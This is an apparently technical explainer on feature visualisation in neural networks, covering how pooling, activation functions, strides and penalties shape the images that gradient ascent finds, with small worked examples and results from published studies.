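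Keeping the run with the highest activation, as Erhan and colleagues did, may not give the clearest picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts the responses of brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. Activation varied between restarts, and how recognisable the images were varied more. The clearest face, with an eye, nose and mouth, did not come from the run with the highest activation. Even runs with identical random seeds diverged because of tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor, though the images still looked like faces.

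The paper recommends inspecting several restarts and choosing a representative image by eye, which is sensible for picking an illustration. But a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one, so the chosen image cannot be used as evidence that the region prefers faces.

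## Why does the kind of pooling decide which input is preferred?

Different kinds of pooling would lead to different preferred images even if the search always found the best one. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found evidence of this in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* while trying to explain why networks with random filters recognised objects surprisingly well. (A filter is the set of weights that a convolution applies at every position.) Their network took the absolute value of each filter response, normalised the local contrast and averaged neighbouring results. They used the gradient to compute preferred inputs for the neurons after pooling.

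The filters were random, but their preferred inputs were gratings, or patterns of parallel stripes. These gratings were faint and noisy but similar to those of trained filters, and shifting them hardly changed the response. The course slides *Neural networks*, which reproduce these images, conclude that neurons built on random filters are still sensitive to a particular frequency, or stripe spacing. Since the filters were untrained, the stripes must come from the way the network applies them and combines their responses.

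### Four pixels and four kinds of pooling

Four pixels in a ring are enough to show the effect. The filter (1, −1) subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, and the right-hand neighbour of the last pixel is the first. The four responses are therefore

$$x_1 - x_2,\quad x_2 - x_3,\quad x_3 - x_4,\quad x_4 - x_1.$$

The image must have norm 1. The alternating pattern ½(1, −1, 1, −1) produces responses of 1, −1, 1 and −1. A single edge, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, produces 1.41, −0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table gives each image's score under four kinds of pooling.

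| Pooling | Alternating pattern | Single edge |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1.41 |
| Plain average | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, then sum | 2 | 1.41 |

Max pooling prefers the single edge. As with any linear neuron, a single response is largest when the image is a rescaled copy of the filter, and here that largest value is √2. The maximum of the four responses has the same limit. A copy of the filter at any of the four positions reaches it, so there are four equally good images. The same argument works for any filter that fits inside the pooled region. If the filter is random noise, the preferred input under max pooling is that same noise, surrounded by grey. (Max pooling also affects the search, since only the winning position passes on a gradient.)

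Square pooling, which adds up the squared responses, prefers the alternating pattern. Each pixel takes part in two responses, and in the alternating pattern it differs from both of its neighbours, so it contributes fully to both. The single edge has one very strong response, but the two responses beside it are weak and the fourth is zero.

Plain averaging gives zero for every image, because each pixel enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the four pixels form a line instead of a ring, there are only three responses, and they add up to $x_1 - x_4$. The neuron then prefers (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2, which depends more on where the pooled region ends than on what the filter detects. Jarrett and colleagues saw this cancellation in practice. With random filters and a single stage of filtering and pooling, their network recognised 12.1% of images when it only averaged the responses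 and 53.3% when it first took absolute values and normalised the contrast.

With a ReLU before the sum, the alternating pattern again gets the highest score. The four responses on the ring always add up to zero, so the score, which is the sum of the positive ones, is half the total magnitude. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total magnitude of four numbers is at most twice the square root of their summed squares. The summed squares never exceed 4, so the total magnitude is at most 4 and the score at most 2, which the alternating pattern reaches. Taking absolute values instead of applying a ReLU doubles every score, so the preferred image stays the same.

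All four neurons have the same filter and differ only in what happens after it, but someone who saw only their preferred inputs might describe one as an edge detector and another as a texture detector.

### The preferred input under square pooling

*On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) finds the preferred input under square pooling for almost any filter. One neuron pools over a region of $n$ by $n$ pixels. A filter $f$ of $k$ by $k$ weights slides across the region, and the neuron adds up the squares of all the filter's responses. In the first theorem the convolution is circular, so the filter wraps around at the borders, as on the ring. The image has norm 1.

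Under these conditions, a preferred input is a sinusoid, a grating whose brightness rises and falls smoothly:

$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt2}{n}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi v m}{n} + \frac{2\pi h s}{n} + \varphi\right).$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $v$ and $h$ are the numbers of cycles down and across the region. The filter determines $v$ and $h$, which together give the frequency at which it is strongest. The phase $\varphi$, which sets the position of the stripes, can take any value.

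The proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes any image as a sum of waves. A circular convolution changes the strength and phase of each wave but never turns one frequency into another. Let $F_j$ be the factor by which the filter multiplies the wave at frequency $j$, and let $E_j$ be that wave's share of the image's squared norm. The neuron's activation is then

$$p(x) = \sum_j |F_j|^2 E_j, \qquad \sum_j E_j = 1.$$

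This is a weighted average of the numbers $|F_j|^2$. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the best image has all its contrast at the filter's strongest frequency. The phase doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the score.

On the ring of four pixels, the filter (1, −1) has a squared strength of 0 for a uniform image, 2 for a one-cycle wave and 4 for the alternating pattern. The single edge has half its squared norm in the one-cycle wave and half in the alternating pattern, so its score is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, as in the table.

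The filter (1, 0, −1) subtracts from each pixel the one two places along. It responds most strongly to the wave with one cycle, whose phase is free. Every image of the form $(a, b, -a, -b)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac12$ produces the responses $2a$, $2b$, $-2a$ and $-2b$, whose squares add up to $8(a^2 + b^2) = 4$. These images form a circle, and moving around it slides the wave along the ring. The filter (1, −1) has only two preferred inputs, the alternating pattern and its negative, because shifting the pattern by one pixel just reverses its sign.

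The theorem also requires that the filter not be strongest at frequency zero, which corresponds to uniform brightness. If it is, the preferred input is a uniform image. This happens with every filter whose weights are all positive, such as a blur. For example, the preferred input for the filter (1, 1) on the ring is ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 4, while the alternating pattern scores 0.

Saxe and colleagues point out that, contrary to intuition, a random filter's preferred input does not look random. The filter contains many frequencies, but one is slightly stronger than the rest, and the preferred input puts all its contrast into that frequency. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that ties between frequencies have probability zero if the weights are independent draws from a continuous distribution. If a filter does have ties, any mixture of the tied waves with the right norm is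 equally good.

A square-pooling neuron is a quadratic neuron without a linear term, and its eigenvectors are waves. When the phase is free, the two largest eigenvalues, one for the cosine and one for the sine, are exactly equal, so the random starting point of projected gradient ascent determines where the stripes end up.

### What changes at the borders

Most networks do not wrap their filters around the image. They either pad the image with zeros or apply the filter only where it fits entirely inside the region, which Saxe and colleagues call valid convolution. Their second theorem covers the valid case. If $p_v$ is the activation with valid convolution, and the filter is again not strongest at frequency zero, some sinusoid $x_{\sin}$ satisfies

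$$p_v(x_{\sin}) \ge p_v(x) - \frac{K}{n}, \qquad K = 4k^3\|f\|^2,$$

for every image $x$ of norm 1.

The proof compares valid and circular convolution at each position. Their responses are equal wherever the filter fits inside the region, and circular convolution has extra responses where the filter wraps around. Since squares are never negative, $p_v$ is at most the circular activation for any image. The best score under valid convolution therefore can't exceed the sinusoid's circular score, and the sinusoid's valid score falls short of that by at most the sum of its squared wrapped responses. There are fewer than $2kn$ wrapped responses. Each uses $k^2$ pixels no larger than $\sqrt2/n$, so its square is at most $2k^2\|f\|^2/n^2$. Multiplying these two bounds shows that the shortfall is at most $K/n$.

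This bound is useful only when the region is much larger than the filter. Saxe and colleagues illustrate their result with 6 by 6 filters and 20 by 20 regions, for which $K/n$ is about $43\|f\|^2$. No image of norm 1 can score more than $k^2\|f\|^2$, which is $36\|f\|^2$ here, so the inequality would hold even for a blank grey image. Averaging the sinusoid's score over all phases gives a better figure, because the average is $(n-k+1)^2/n^2$ of its circular score. At least one phase therefore reaches that fraction of the best possible score. The fraction is 56% for these sizes and 90% for a 100 by 100 region with the same filter.

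A sinusoid can score high and still look different from the true preferred input. On a line of four pixels, the filter (1, −1) has three responses, and the alternating pattern scores 3. The best image is (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), which scores 3.41. It also alternates, but it fades towards the ends because each end pixel affects only one response, so contrast there adds less to the score. In the images that Saxe and colleagues computed for random filters, the preferred inputs for the two kinds of convolution also differed mainly near the border.

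### Simple and complex cells

Long before anyone built these networks, Hubel and Wiesel distinguished two kinds of cell in the cat's primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes or bars of a certain orientation at a certain position. A complex cell is just as selective for the orientation and spacing of stripes but responds to them at any position within its receptive field. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) compares the filter layers of a convolutional network to simple cells and its pooling layers to complex cells.

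Cadena, Weis and colleagues describe two models of the complex cell in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. The energy model squares the responses of two Gabor filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle and adds the squares, so its response is the same for every phase. Hubel and Wiesel's model pools over many simple cells that prefer different phases, and it is only approximately invariant to phase if those cells vary.

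Square pooling with the filter (1, 0, −1) on the ring is a small energy model. The third and fourth responses are the first two with their signs reversed, so the score simplifies to

$$2(x_1 - x_3)^2 + 2(x_2 - x_4)^2.$$

The two differences use the same filter one pixel apart, which is a quarter of a cycle for a wave four pixels long. With other filters, square pooling on a ring adds up one such energy model for each frequency, weighted by the filter's squared strength at that frequency. A random filter gives some weight to nearly all frequencies, so a neuron that tolerates shifts perfectly can still be much less selective than a complex cell.

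With other kinds of pooling, the wave's phase still affects the response. Two positions of the same wave show the difference for the filter (1, 0, −1).

| Pooling | (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | ½(1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 1.41 | 1 |
| ReLU, then sum | 1.41 | 2 |

The response is strongest for the first image with max pooling and for the second with the ReLU sum. In both cases, the less favoured position still produces 71% of the best response, but a perfect search would return only the favoured one. Cadena and colleagues make the same point about Hubel and Wiesel's model. In their simulation, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase, but only one image is best, so the search produces one Gabor patch for this complex cell, just as it does for a simple cell.

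### Stripes without training

The neurons that Jarrett and colleagues studied took absolute values instead of squares, so the theorems don't apply to them directly, but part of the argument does. For $N$ responses on a ring, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total magnitude to $\sqrt N$ times the square root of their summed squares, and the first theorem limits the summed squares. The average magnitude of a sine wave is 90% of its root-mean-square value, so for at least one phase, a sinusoid at the filter's strongest frequency reaches at least 90% of the best possible score. This makes the gratings from random filters unsurprising, although the calculation leaves out the contrast normalisation.

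Under square pooling, almost any filter produces an image of a grating, though training can change the grating's frequency and orientation. A clean, regular image is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to detect the pattern in it. It is more useful to compare the network with an untrained copy. If both produce gratings, the evidence of learning has to come from differences between them, such as certain orientations being more common in the trained network.

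The preferred input also omits most of the information in the filter. A 6 by 6 filter has 36 weights, but under circular square pooling the preferred pattern depends only on which frequency is strongest. On the ring, the filters (1, −1) and (1, −0.1) both prefer the alternating pattern. The first neuron doesn't respond to a uniform image. The second, whose filter nearly copies each pixel, gives the uniform image 0.81, about two thirds of the 1.21 it gives the alternating pattern.

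The stripes depend on convolution as well as on pooling, because the proof requires the same filter at every position. Saxe and colleagues removed this feature by using a different random filter at each location. Classification accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on one set of object images and 1.5 on another. These networks still did better than a classifier that worked directly on the pixels, so the preference for sinusoids can explain only part of why random filters do well. (The accuracy of an untrained network is a useful control in its own right, and Saxe and colleagues recommend reporting it.)

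### How far the result extends to deeper networks

Both theorems cover one layer with one filter, on a single greyscale image, with square pooling over the whole region. Later work on the singular values of convolutional layers relaxes some of these limits. A layer's largest singular value is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an input's norm. The input that achieves this also maximises the sum of the layer's squared outputs, so it is the preferred input of an imaginary neuron that square-pools the entire layer.

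*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) covers circular convolutions with many input and output channels. Each frequency has its own small matrix, and the singular values of these matrices together are the singular values of the layer. The input that produces the strongest response is again a single wave, but its strength and phase can differ between channels. For example, a filter that applies (1, −1) to the red pixels on the ring and (−2, 2) to the green ones responds most strongly to alternating stripes in both colours, with the green stripes twice as strong and opposite in sign. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses circular convolution to approximate ordinary convolution, as Saxe and colleagues did in their second theorem, but for whole layers.

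Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extend the argument to stacks of layers. If all the convolutions are circular, move one pixel at a time and have no activation functions between them, the whole stack still responds most strongly to a single wave. This remains true if a connection skips the stack, or if the stack includes normalisation layers, which act like part of the convolution once training is over.

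Tsuzuku and Sato show that when a layer reduces the resolution, through average pooling or a filter that moves several pixels at a time, the input that gives the strongest response can be a mixture of a few waves. These waves become indistinguishable when the layer keeps only some positions. For example, if the filter (1, −1) moves two pixels at a time around the ring, only $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_3 - x_4$ remain. Under square pooling, the alternating pattern and the single edge then both score 2, the maximum, so stripes are no longer preferred over an isolated edge.

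Tsuzuku and Sato's proofs do not cover max pooling or activation functions. A ReLU breaks the argument because it sets the values at some positions to zero and not others, depending on the image, so the network no longer treats every position alike and one frequency can turn into several. To test whether real networks are still sensitive to particular frequencies, Tsuzuku and Sato added single waves to images and counted how often the predictions changed. Most convolutional networks were especially sensitive to certain frequencies, while a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons mostly was not. This supports the idea that convolution causes the sensitivity. However, all these networks were trained, so the experiment isolates the effect of architecture less cleanly than tests with random filters do.

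*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) makes a much broader conjecture, that visualisations of deep networks succeed mainly because of the networks' structure rather than their training. The paper's argument draws on feature inversion, which reconstructs a picture from a network's responses to it. An untrained network can do well at inversion by preserving information about the picture, so good reconstructions don't show that any single neuron prefers a recognisable pattern.

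Cadena and colleagues found evidence against the broad conjecture, at least for invariance. They studied VGG-19, a deep network trained to classify photographs, and searched for sets of images that all activated a neuron strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. They then repeated the search in a copy with random weights. All 256 channels they tested in one of the earlier layers tolerated more variation than channels in the random copy. In the trained network, the search could at least double the smallest difference between images while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum, and for some neurons it could increase that difference a hundredfold, but it achieved nothing comparable in the random network.

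This is compatible with the theorems, because VGG-19 uses ReLUs and max pooling, and neither guarantees a free phase. Architecture still mattered in the trained networks. ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task but has connections that skip layers, had far less phase invariance than VGG-19 in the corresponding layers.

Comparisons with the brain have led to a similar dispute over how much an architecture provides without training. Some studies reported that untrained networks predict activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) as well as trained ones or better. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) re-examines one such result by the same author, in which the untrained network did better on images of 224 pixels but not on images of 32 pixels, the size used in training. A normalisation convention caused this result. When the comparison method was fixed in advance,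 the trained network did better in two brain-imaging datasets, however finely the analysis pooled the network's responses.

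## How do activation functions and pooling layers interfere with the search?

Even if a neuron has a single best image, gradient ascent may never reach it. Activation functions and pooling layers can make the gradient zero, point it towards a false peak or fill it with fine grid patterns. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies change the path of the search or even the neuron.

### Where the response is flat

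A sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. At a pre-activation of 10, its slope is about 0.000045. If a sigmoid neuron has weights of 3 and −4 and the image's norm must equal 4, the largest possible pre-activation is 20. An image that reaches only 10 still produces an output of 0.99995. The output's gradient at that image has a length of about 0.0002, so a step of size 1 hardly moves the image, and the search stalls 60 degrees away from the preferred input. The search also stalls at a pre-activation of −10, where the slope is the same but the output is almost zero.

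The usual remedy is to maximise the pre-activation, whose gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. The best image stays the same, but sigmoids in earlier layers that have levelled off remain a problem.

A ReLU is flat below zero, so gradient ascent cannot start from an image that leaves the neuron inactive. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(a − 0.5) for an image (a, b) of norm 1, the gradient is zero at (0, 1) and across two thirds of the circle. The pre-activation, a − 0.5, has a gradient of (1, 0), and a step of size 1 along it from (0, 1), rescaled to norm 1, leads to (0.71, 0.71), where the neuron is active. One should still check that the final pre-activation is positive.

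Maximising the target's pre-activation doesn't help if the inactive ReLUs are in earlier layers. Lucid, the code library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, instead temporarily changes the gradient at the ReLUs without changing their outputs. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* implements a version of this rule in PyTorch. For each image, the code computes the ordinary gradient at a ReLU layer and keeps it if any part is nonzero. If all of it is zero, the code passes the incoming gradient back through the inactive ReLUs as if they weren't there, except where this would push a negative pre-activation even lower. After 16 steps, it uses only the ordinary gradient.

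For ReLU(a − 0.5), the altered gradient at (0, 1) is (1, 0), so the search can start. But sixteen steps may not be enough, because with a step size of 0.02, the neuron becomes active only after about 28 steps.

Lucid's rule also does nothing when only some of a layer's ReLUs are inactive, because it applies only when the layer's gradient is zero. Suppose a neuron computes 3·ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(b). At the image (a, b) = (0, 1), the second ReLU is active and the gradient is (0, 1). This is parallel to the image, so the search stops with a response of 1, although the best image, (0.95, 0.32), gives 1.66.

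A leaky ReLU has a small slope below zero instead of a flat line. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) proposes using one slope to compute the response and another to compute the gradient. In the example, we could compute the response with the ordinary ReLU and the gradient with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs. The search direction at (0, 1) then becomes (1.5, 1), and a step of size 1 leads to (0.6, 0.8). Both ReLUs are active there, and ordinary gradient ascent finds the best image from there.

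However, the altered direction can lead away from a true maximum. If a neuron computes ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5), then (0, 1) is a best image, with a response of 1. With a backward slope of 0.25, the search direction there is (−0.5, 1), and the search moves to (−0.45, 0.89), where the response is only 0.89. Finishing with ordinary gradients, as Lucid does, is therefore safer.

### Max pooling and the winning position

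Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position with the largest response, so the search can settle on a lower peak. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, its norm must equal 1, and a neuron computes f = max(a, 0.9b). At (0.6, 0.8) the two responses are 0.6 and 0.72. The second is larger, so the gradient is (0, 0.9). Every step increases b, and the search ends at (0, 1) with a response of 0.9. Exactly half of all starting images lead to this peak instead of the higher one at (1, 0), where the response is 1.

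Restarts are one remedy. Another is to share the gradient among the positions while still computing the true maximum in the forward pass. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, give the position with response $z_i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where a larger temperature $\tau$ makes the shares more equal. They use $\tau = 0.3$. In the example, this is not enough, and the search from (0.6, 0.8) still ends close to (0, 1). With $\tau = 1$ it settles at (0.85, 0.52). The response there is 0.85, which is lower than at the false peak, but the first pixel now wins and ordinary gradient steps lead to (1, 0).

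*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses a different rule, which splits the gradient in proportion to the responses. If the responses are positive, this is equivalent to climbing a different function, because

$$\sum_i z_i \nabla z_i = \nabla\Big(\tfrac12 \sum_i z_i^2\Big).$$

The search therefore moves in the direction that square pooling would give. In the example it reaches (1, 0), the correct answer. But for f = max(a, b), the search direction at (0.6, 0.8) is parallel to the image, so the search stays there with a response of 0.8, although 1 is possible. Square pooling and max pooling can also respond most strongly to quite different images, and then this rule moves the search towards the wrong one.

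Other researchers replace max pooling throughout, in the forward pass as well. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) replaced it with average pooling in VGG-19 and reports better gradient flow and slightly cleaner images. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, used L2 pooling, the square root of a blurred sum of squares:

$$L_2(x) = \sqrt{g * x^2},$$

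where $g$ is a blurring window 6 pixels wide. They were testing whether VGG-16 represents shifts, rotations and changes of size smoothly. With max pooling, the images they synthesised between two shifted copies of a picture looked like double exposures. They blamed the pooling layers for keeping only every second position without blurring enough first, and L2 pooling removed most of these artefacts.

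Replacing the pooling in both the forward and backward passes visualises a different network. In the two-pixel example, the preferred image under average pooling is (0.74, 0.67), which gives the original neuron a response of only 0.74. This doesn't matter if the aim is to generate textures. Hénaff and Simoncelli call theirs a modified network and suggest retraining it to make use of the new responses. Changing only the backward pass doesn't change the network's responses, so the activation reported for the final image is the original neuron's.

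### When a modified gradient draws the picture

Changing only the backward pass has a less obvious drawback, which became clear in attribution, the task of finding which parts of a given photograph influence a neuron. Two early methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, modify the gradient at every ReLU. DeconvNet passes back only positive gradients, and guided backpropagation does the same but only where the ReLU is active. Both produce much clearer pictures than the ordinary gradient.

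*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) tested guided backpropagation and DeconvNet on untrained networks. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods turned a photograph of a tabby cat into a recognisable picture, while the ordinary gradient gave noise. In a random three-layer network, DeconvNet also gave noise until the researchers added max pooling. According to the paper, the pictures are recognisable because both methods partly reconstruct the input photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which describes a method for highlighting the image regions that matter for a class, reports that its maps distinguished less well between classes with the guided backpropagation rule, although they located objects slightly better.

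This result doesn't carry over directly to a search that starts from noise, because there is no photograph to reconstruct. But it shows that a modified gradient can create recognisable structure by itself, so the comparison with an untrained copy matters here too.

### Grids from strides and pooling

Layers that skip positions add regular patterns to the gradient. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how. If a filter is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so some pixels belong to two windows and others to only one. In two dimensions, some pixels belong to four windows, which produces a checkerboard. Several such layers can add grids at several scales.

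For example, suppose the filter (1, 1, 1) moves two pixels at a time along a line of seven pixels and a neuron adds up its three responses. The gradient is

$$(1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1).$$

This is also the direction of the preferred input. At norm 1, the preferred input gives a response of 3.61, while a uniformly bright image gives 3.40. The grid therefore reflects a real property of this neuron, which depends more on some pixels than on others, rather than an error in the search. Removing the grid makes the image easier to read but lowers the activation.

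If the filter's width is a multiple of the stride, every pixel away from the border belongs to the same number of windows. Odena and colleagues found that image generators with such filters still often learned weights that caused a milder grid. They also showed that shifting the image by a different amount at each step cancels some of the grid in DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture.

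Max pooling creates a less regular pattern of gradients. With non-overlapping 2 by 2 windows, it passes the gradient to only one of the four positions in each window, and which one depends on the image. Average pooling gives each position a quarter of the window's gradient.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The amount jumped at the max-pooling layers. Untrained networks behaved similarly, so training is not the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect in both networks, but the VGG-16 result is easier to interpret because in ResNet-50 they also replaced the strided convolutions. In VGG-16, max pooling also added less fine detail with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but a stride of 4 made little further difference.

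Muzellec and colleagues then removed the fine detail from the gradient and found that it predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before. They conclude that this detail is mostly noise. However, a search changes the image along the gradient itself, not in arbitrary directions. For a small step, the expected rise in activation is proportional to the gradient's squared norm, and fine detail counts towards that norm as much as any other part of the gradient. A search without constraints on fine detail therefore accumulates it, which is why many methods penalise high frequencies or search in Fourier space.

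### Softmax as a target

A class's softmax probability also depends on the other classes' scores, so researchers often maximise the class's own score instead. The two targets can give very different images. Suppose an image has two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and norm 1, and two classes have scores $z_1 = 3a + 4b$ and $z_2 = 4b$. The first class's score is highest at $(a, b) = (0.6, 0.8)$, but its softmax probability depends only on $z_1 - z_2 = 3a$, so it is highest at $(1, 0)$.

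| Image | Score of class 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.86 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |

The first image maximises the score and the second maximises the probability. The second pixel is the strongest evidence for class 1 but equally strong evidence for class 2, so it disappears from the probability image.

Softmax also slows the search, because the gradient of the probability can be very small:

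$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

With a thousand equally likely classes, $p_i$ is 0.001, so the gradient is tiny at the start. It becomes tiny again as $p_i$ approaches 1, because the bracket approaches zero. This fits the suggestion in *Feature Visualization* that softmax is hard to optimise through. Maximising $\log p_i$ instead removes the factor $p_i$, but the article reports that this didn't seem to help.

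That result is weaker evidence against the suggestion than it looks. The gradients of $p_i$ and $\log p_i$ point in the same direction and differ only in length. The article generally makes its images with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients and so cancels much of that difference. The logarithm's failure therefore doesn't show whether the poor images come from the search or from the target.

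### GELUs, gates and transformers

Many current networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The GELU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It has no flat region, but it does not always increase with $z$. As $z$ decreases from zero, the GELU falls to about −0.17 at $z = -0.75$ and then rises back towards zero.

GELU has a negative slope for some inputs, which can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, $(a, b)$, and norm 1, and a GELU neuron has the pre-activation $4a - 2$. At (0, 1) the pre-activation is −2 and the slope is −0.085, so gradient ascent makes the first pixel darker. It ends at (−1, 0) with a response of almost zero, while (1, 0) gives 1.95. About 60% of starting images lead to (−1, 0). Maximising the pre-activation instead avoids the problem for the target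 neuron, but not for GELUs in earlier layers.

A newer group of methods deals with those layers by dropping part of the gradient. The slope of the GELU has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,z\,\Phi(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z).$$

The first part treats $\Phi(z)$ as a fixed weight, or gate, and the second accounts for how the gate changes. At $z = -2$, the first part is 0.023 and the second is −0.108. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of every layer in a vision transformer splits in the same way. In attention layers, which mix information between patches of the image, the first part holds the mixing weights fixed and the second describes how they change. Wróbel and colleagues keep only the first part, as do Satkiewicz and colleagues, who call the result a pullback. In the GELU example, this leaves a slope of 0.023, which pushes the search in the right direction.

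Ignoring the gradient through the activation function can lead the search to a weaker response. Gated units, which some transformers use, multiply one weighted sum by a gate that depends on another, so there is no single pre-activation to maximise. For example, a unit might compute $a\,\sigma(4b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $a$ and $b$ are the pixels of an input with length 1. If the search treats the gate as constant when computing the gradient, it only increases $a$ and ends at (1, 0), with a response of 0.5. The ordinary gradient also increases $b$, which opens the gate, and leads to (0.89, 0.45), with a response of 0.77.

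Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a VGG network and the transformer PVT. In the two convolutional networks, an exact pullback equals the gradient, so they softened the ReLUs and max pooling in the backward pass. Ten steps of pullback ascent towards the class "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, while gradient ascent usually produced noise. Pullback ascent also scored 2.8 to 5.5 times better on infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts changes in the network's output when the image changes.

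Satkiewicz and colleagues' results are less clear on whether each image is specific to its target. One test compares the explanations for different classes, and its ideal score is zero. ResNet-50 scored 0.002 with gradient ascent and 0.212 with pullback ascent. They suggest that the higher score may partly reflect features the classes share. Their experiments target class scores, and they leave hidden neurons to future work.

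Normalisation layers affect the size of the gradient. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales the numbers that describe each patch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying those numbers by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller. A fixed step size can therefore be too large at low contrast and too small at high contrast. Rescaling the gradient corrects this. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't cause this problem after training.

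Transformers also produce grids. A typical vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each, so the gradient tends to repeat every 16 pixels. Wróbel and colleagues found that the grid remained after they dropped the second part of the gradient. They reduced it by averaging over slightly shifted and rotated copies of the photograph, then added random noise to suppress other fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues had found that filtering out fine detail helped less in transformers than in convolutional networks. These findings are compatible because a grid that repeats every 16 pixels is much coarser than a checkerboard that repeats every two.

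The grid's similarity across photographs doesn't justify removing it from a preferred input. A linear neuron's gradient is the same for every image, and it is exactly the neuron's preferred pattern. Wróbel and colleagues argue that the grid is uninformative because it is similar for every photograph, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain the response to one photograph.

Strange images from a transformer are hard to interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi found periodic dots and lines in the images for the first two layers of a vision transformer. They also found that the images for its classes were more diffuse than those for the classes of convolutional networks. They attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole picture. Repeating the search on an untrained copy would show how many of the dots and lines come from dividing the image into patches.

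## What changes when the image is regularised or built from frequencies?

In a deep network, gradient ascent on raw pixels usually ends in noise that activates the neuron strongly. Strides and pooling add fine grids to the gradient, but noise would be likely even without them, because most of the waves that make up an image are fine. In a 224 by 224 image, only about 1.2% of the waves have stripes more than 16 pixels apart. A gradient spread evenly over all waves would put nearly 99% of its energy (squared strength) into finer detail. In photographs, a wave's energy falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so more than half of the total is in that coarsest 1.2%.

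In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggest another cause of the fine detail in the images. In the first layer of networks trained on photographs, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest had 5.4. A second-layer neuron that uses both probably needs much larger weights on the high-frequency filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which amplify fine detail.

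Researchers have tried to suppress the noise by changing the score, the search path or the set of allowed images. The meaning of the final image depends on which of these they change.

### Penalties on pixels

A penalty $R$ measures something undesirable about the image, and the search maximises $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

The L2 penalty is the squared norm, $R(x) = \|x\|^2$. All images of the same norm have the same penalty, so the image with the highest penalised score also activates the neuron most among images of its norm. The penalty therefore only selects a norm, and it suppresses fine noise no better than a norm constraint. Yosinski and colleagues implement it by multiplying the image by a number slightly below 1 after each gradient step.

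Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, one common version is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big).$$

This penalty moves the maximum. The earlier neuron, with weights of 3 and −4 on two pixels, $a$ and $b$, has a preferred input of (0.6, −0.8) at norm 1. If the penalty is $\lambda|a - b|$, setting $\lambda = 2$ moves the maximum to (0.45, −0.89) and lowers the response from 5 to 4.92. When $\lambda$ is 3.5 or more, the maximum is at (−0.71, −0.71), a uniformly dark image with a response of only 0.71. Someone who saw only that image would think the neuron detects darkness, when it mainly detects a difference between the pixels.

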